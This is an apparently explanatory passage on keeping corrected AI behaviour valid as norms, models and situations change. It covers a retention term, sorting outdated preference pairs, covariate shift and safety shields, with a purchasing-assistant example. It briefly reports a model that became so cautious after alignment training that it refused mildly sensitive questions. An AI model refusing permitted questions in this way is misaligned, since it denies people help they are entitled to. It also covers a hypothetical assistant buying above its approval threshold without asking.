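A simplified version shows when the retention term helps. Let b be the probability that the assistant buys something without asking, and b_old the same probability for its earlier version. Let y be 1 if the new corrections call for buying and 0 if they call for asking. If both penalties are squared distances, training minimises (b − y)² + λ(b − b_old)², which gives

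b = (y + λ · b_old) / (1 + λ)

If there are no new corrections about an item, only the retention term applies, and b stays at b_old.

| Request | Correct now | Earlier assistant bought without asking | New assistant, λ = 1 | New assistant, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 toner, no new corrections | Buy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $620 chair, after the threshold rises | Buy | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| $5,000 contract | Ask | 100% | 50% | 75% |

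The term protects the assistant's behaviour with toner, which further training might otherwise disturb. It preserves an outdated rule for the chair and a mistake for the contract, even though the company never changed its rule on contracts. The term is therefore safe only where the earlier model gave the correct answer and that answer is still correct.

Chen and colleagues recognise that what AI systems should be aligned to changes over time. They complain that researchers confuse a model's loss of previously compliant behaviour with a contradiction between two norms in force, and that most methods address only the loss. A raised threshold is neither problem, because the $500 rule is no longer in force. Favouring newer preferences, one option they discuss, would weaken the old rule for the chair, but it would also weaken the valid corrections about toner.

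A better approach is to sort the corrections first. In *The Realignment Problem*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of answers, using a stronger model to check each answer against a new policy. If the preferred answer still complied, they kept the pair and applied the retention term to it. If only the rejected answer complied, they reversed the preference. If neither complied, they trained the model away from both. Reversing every outdated pair would be a mistake, because if the company banned the assistant from handling furniture at all, "buy the chair" and "ask about the chair" would both be wrong.

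In the later conference version, *TRACE*, 70.7% of a Llama model's answers complied with the new policy after this procedure, compared with 58.1% without the sorting. Removing the retention term, which covered only valid pairs, raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1. Even with the full procedure, nearly three in ten answers broke the new policy, and in the earlier version human judges usually preferred a model retrained on fully relabelled data.

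### Can fixing observed failures make a system safe?

Whether a correction is valid depends on the target, so a new model, which changes the learned rule, does not in itself make old corrections obsolete. If the company still requires approval at $500 and above, the note about the chair is valid for every model it uses. People who confuse the two kinds of change sometimes dismiss a file of corrections because developers recorded them against an older model's mistakes and the new model makes different ones. The main exceptions are corrections that depend on the model's ability, such as "say you don't know", which a new model can make obsolete.

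A correction's usefulness for training does change. *StalePO* (2026) examines human editors' corrections to an older system's translations. The corrected translations are worse than the current model's own on most measures of quality, but better on the few where that model is weak. The current model shouldn't copy them wholesale, though it can still learn from what the editors fixed. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 preference pairs by their value for training at three points in a single training run, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5.

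Each new model changes which corrections are worth training on, but a correction that the model already follows is still worth keeping as a test, because a later update may undo it. *FlipGuard* (2024) calls this "update regression" and gives the example of a model that became so cautious after alignment training that it refused mildly sensitive questions.

The opposite mistake is to treat covariate shift as no shift at all and conclude that the old tests still certify the system because the norm has not changed. The old tests still have the right answers, so a system that fails one is making a mistake, but passing them does not show how it handles new kinds of request. Suppose the assistant makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen requests from before the contract tool arrived. With 95% confidence, its error rate on the old mix is below about 0.3%. If contracts then replace a tenth of the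 requests, its overall error rate could be as high as 10.3%, because the test contained no contracts and the assistant might get all of them wrong.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) gives a physical example involving a safety shield, software that overrides a learned controller when its next action could cause a crash. The shield's guarantee depended on assumptions about the vehicle's mass and brakes. When the researchers weakened the brakes or made the vehicle heavier without updating the shield, collisions occurred, even though the aim was still to avoid them. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, but with weak brakes it had to intervene more often.

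If the provider updates the model, the company also has to run the old tests again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, recommends working out which assumptions each update affects and which safety checks to repeat. The argument supports reusing the old tests after the repair, along with new ones for the new situations.

A fixed target keeps past corrections valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will follow them. The most hopeful argument, that errors must run out in time because the target is fixed, relies on the mistake bound, which doesn't limit when errors happen and assumes that the learner never repeats a corrected mistake. Suppose each monthly update makes the assistant forget 1% of the 1,000 corrections it was following, and it repeats each of those mistakes once before managers correct it again. It would make 120 old mistakes a year for as long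 as the company kept its threshold, whereas a perfect learner of that threshold would make at most 10 mistakes in total.

The target may also change. If a system's latest errors all came from new situations, that is evidence that nobody has revised the norms yet, but the company could still raise its threshold next year.

The argument holds if nobody revises the norm, someone notices and corrects every error, and the system keeps following its corrections. Even then, the company would have to survive every mistake up to the limit.
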